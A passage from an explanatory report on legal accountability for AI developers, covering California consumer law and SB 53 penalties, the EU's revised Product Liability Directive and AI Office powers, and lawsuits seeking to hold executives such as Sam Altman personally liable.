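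The general consumer law is in some ways a better tool against false safety claims than SB 53. It isn't limited to catastrophic risk, so it could in principle cover an ordinary false claim on a model card. The civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but a court may find many violations in one misleading campaign, and 400 violations would total $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Bonta may also have some leverage from the safety concessions he obtained from OpenAI in October 2025, before it restructured. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) announced those concessions.

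Even an official with subpoena power may not get the records. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, a hospital investigator would have little hope of getting such records just by asking.

### Missing documents in a European injury claim

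The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give injured people a more direct route to compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's servers. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

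Proving a defect is difficult when the company has all the evidence, so the directive helps the claimant in several steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
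4. The company can still try to prove otherwise.

Suppose the patient in the Calder case was injured in an EU country after the new rules applied to the product. The patient might ask for the tests of the compressed model and a log of its versions. If a defendant company had those files and withheld them, the court would start by presuming that the product was defective.

A court can order a company to disclose only evidence that it has, which could reward companies that never created the files. The directive limits this problem in two ways. First, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred. This can include a product that cannot log its operation when the law requires it to. Second, if a case is so technically complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty even after disclosure, the claimant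 may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so until then the second rule will probably matter more for AI.

The patient would still have to choose whom to sue. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. Compression that made Calder-7 overlook drug names might count as a substantial modification if it raised the risk in a way that Calder hadn't foreseen. This test therefore suits Millrace much better than the AI Act's threshold of a third of the original training computation. Calder might escape liability if it had released the weights as open-source software outside any commercial activity.

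Version records also matter to a manufacturer's defence. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control. A company that points an alias to a new model would therefore find it hard to use this defence for defects in the new model.

### What the EU's AI Office can do

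The European Commission's AI Office can act before anyone is hurt. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

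The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include ignoring a request for documents and deliberately or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which is far more likely to affect its decisions than California's $1 million limit.

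The missing risk tiers could also come up in the EU, because OpenAI uses the same framework to meet the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that follow the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and the public can't read the full report. If OpenAI recorded Astra's tiers there, European officials may already have the answer Midas has been asking for. That would not settle the dispute in California, where the summary has to be public.

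### Whether anyone is personally liable

The penalties in SB 53 and New York's law fall on the developer, which in practice means a company, and the Commission's fines fall on the provider. OpenAI's framework also assigns responsibility to companies and names no individual. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53 and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for the EU's Code.

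Ordinary lawsuits can go further, and some have. An executive isn't usually liable just for holding office, but can be if they personally took part in the wrongdoing or directed it. Several recent complaints show the difference:

| Suit | Who sued | Main legal claims | Individual named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | The state | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Sam Altman |
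| Brooks, amended 2025 | A user | Harm from a rushed release | Sam Altman |
| Lines, June 2026 | A user | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Sam Altman |
| Nonprofits, November 2026 | Four organisations | Unfair competition | None |
| California, November 2026 | The state | Unfair competition, public nuisance | None so far |

Florida's Attorney General is suing OpenAI and wants to hold its chief executive, Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes this as going further than any earlier government action against the company. The state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

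The nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not damages. Private groups can't claim SB 53's penalties, but they can try suing under California's general consumer law, as the nonprofits did. They will have to show that they lost money or property themselves. California's own suit lists the two OpenAI entities and "Does 1–100", placeholders for defendants the state can't yet identify, so it could add individuals later.

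The private suits come closest to addressing who approved a release. In the Brooks case, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges that Altman "personally directed" a strategy of putting a rushed release ahead of vulnerable users' safety. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim that the company failed to warn users, and a card that omitted a known danger could support such a claim. If the card disclosed the danger, it could help the company show that it had warned them.

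All these claims remain allegations. To prove the claim about Altman, the plaintiffs would need to show what he knew and decided. They can't establish that from OpenAI's written procedure, because it lets the chief executive delegate the approval. A sign-off record from the time could show that Altman overruled a warning, or that someone else approved the release and Altman never saw a warning.
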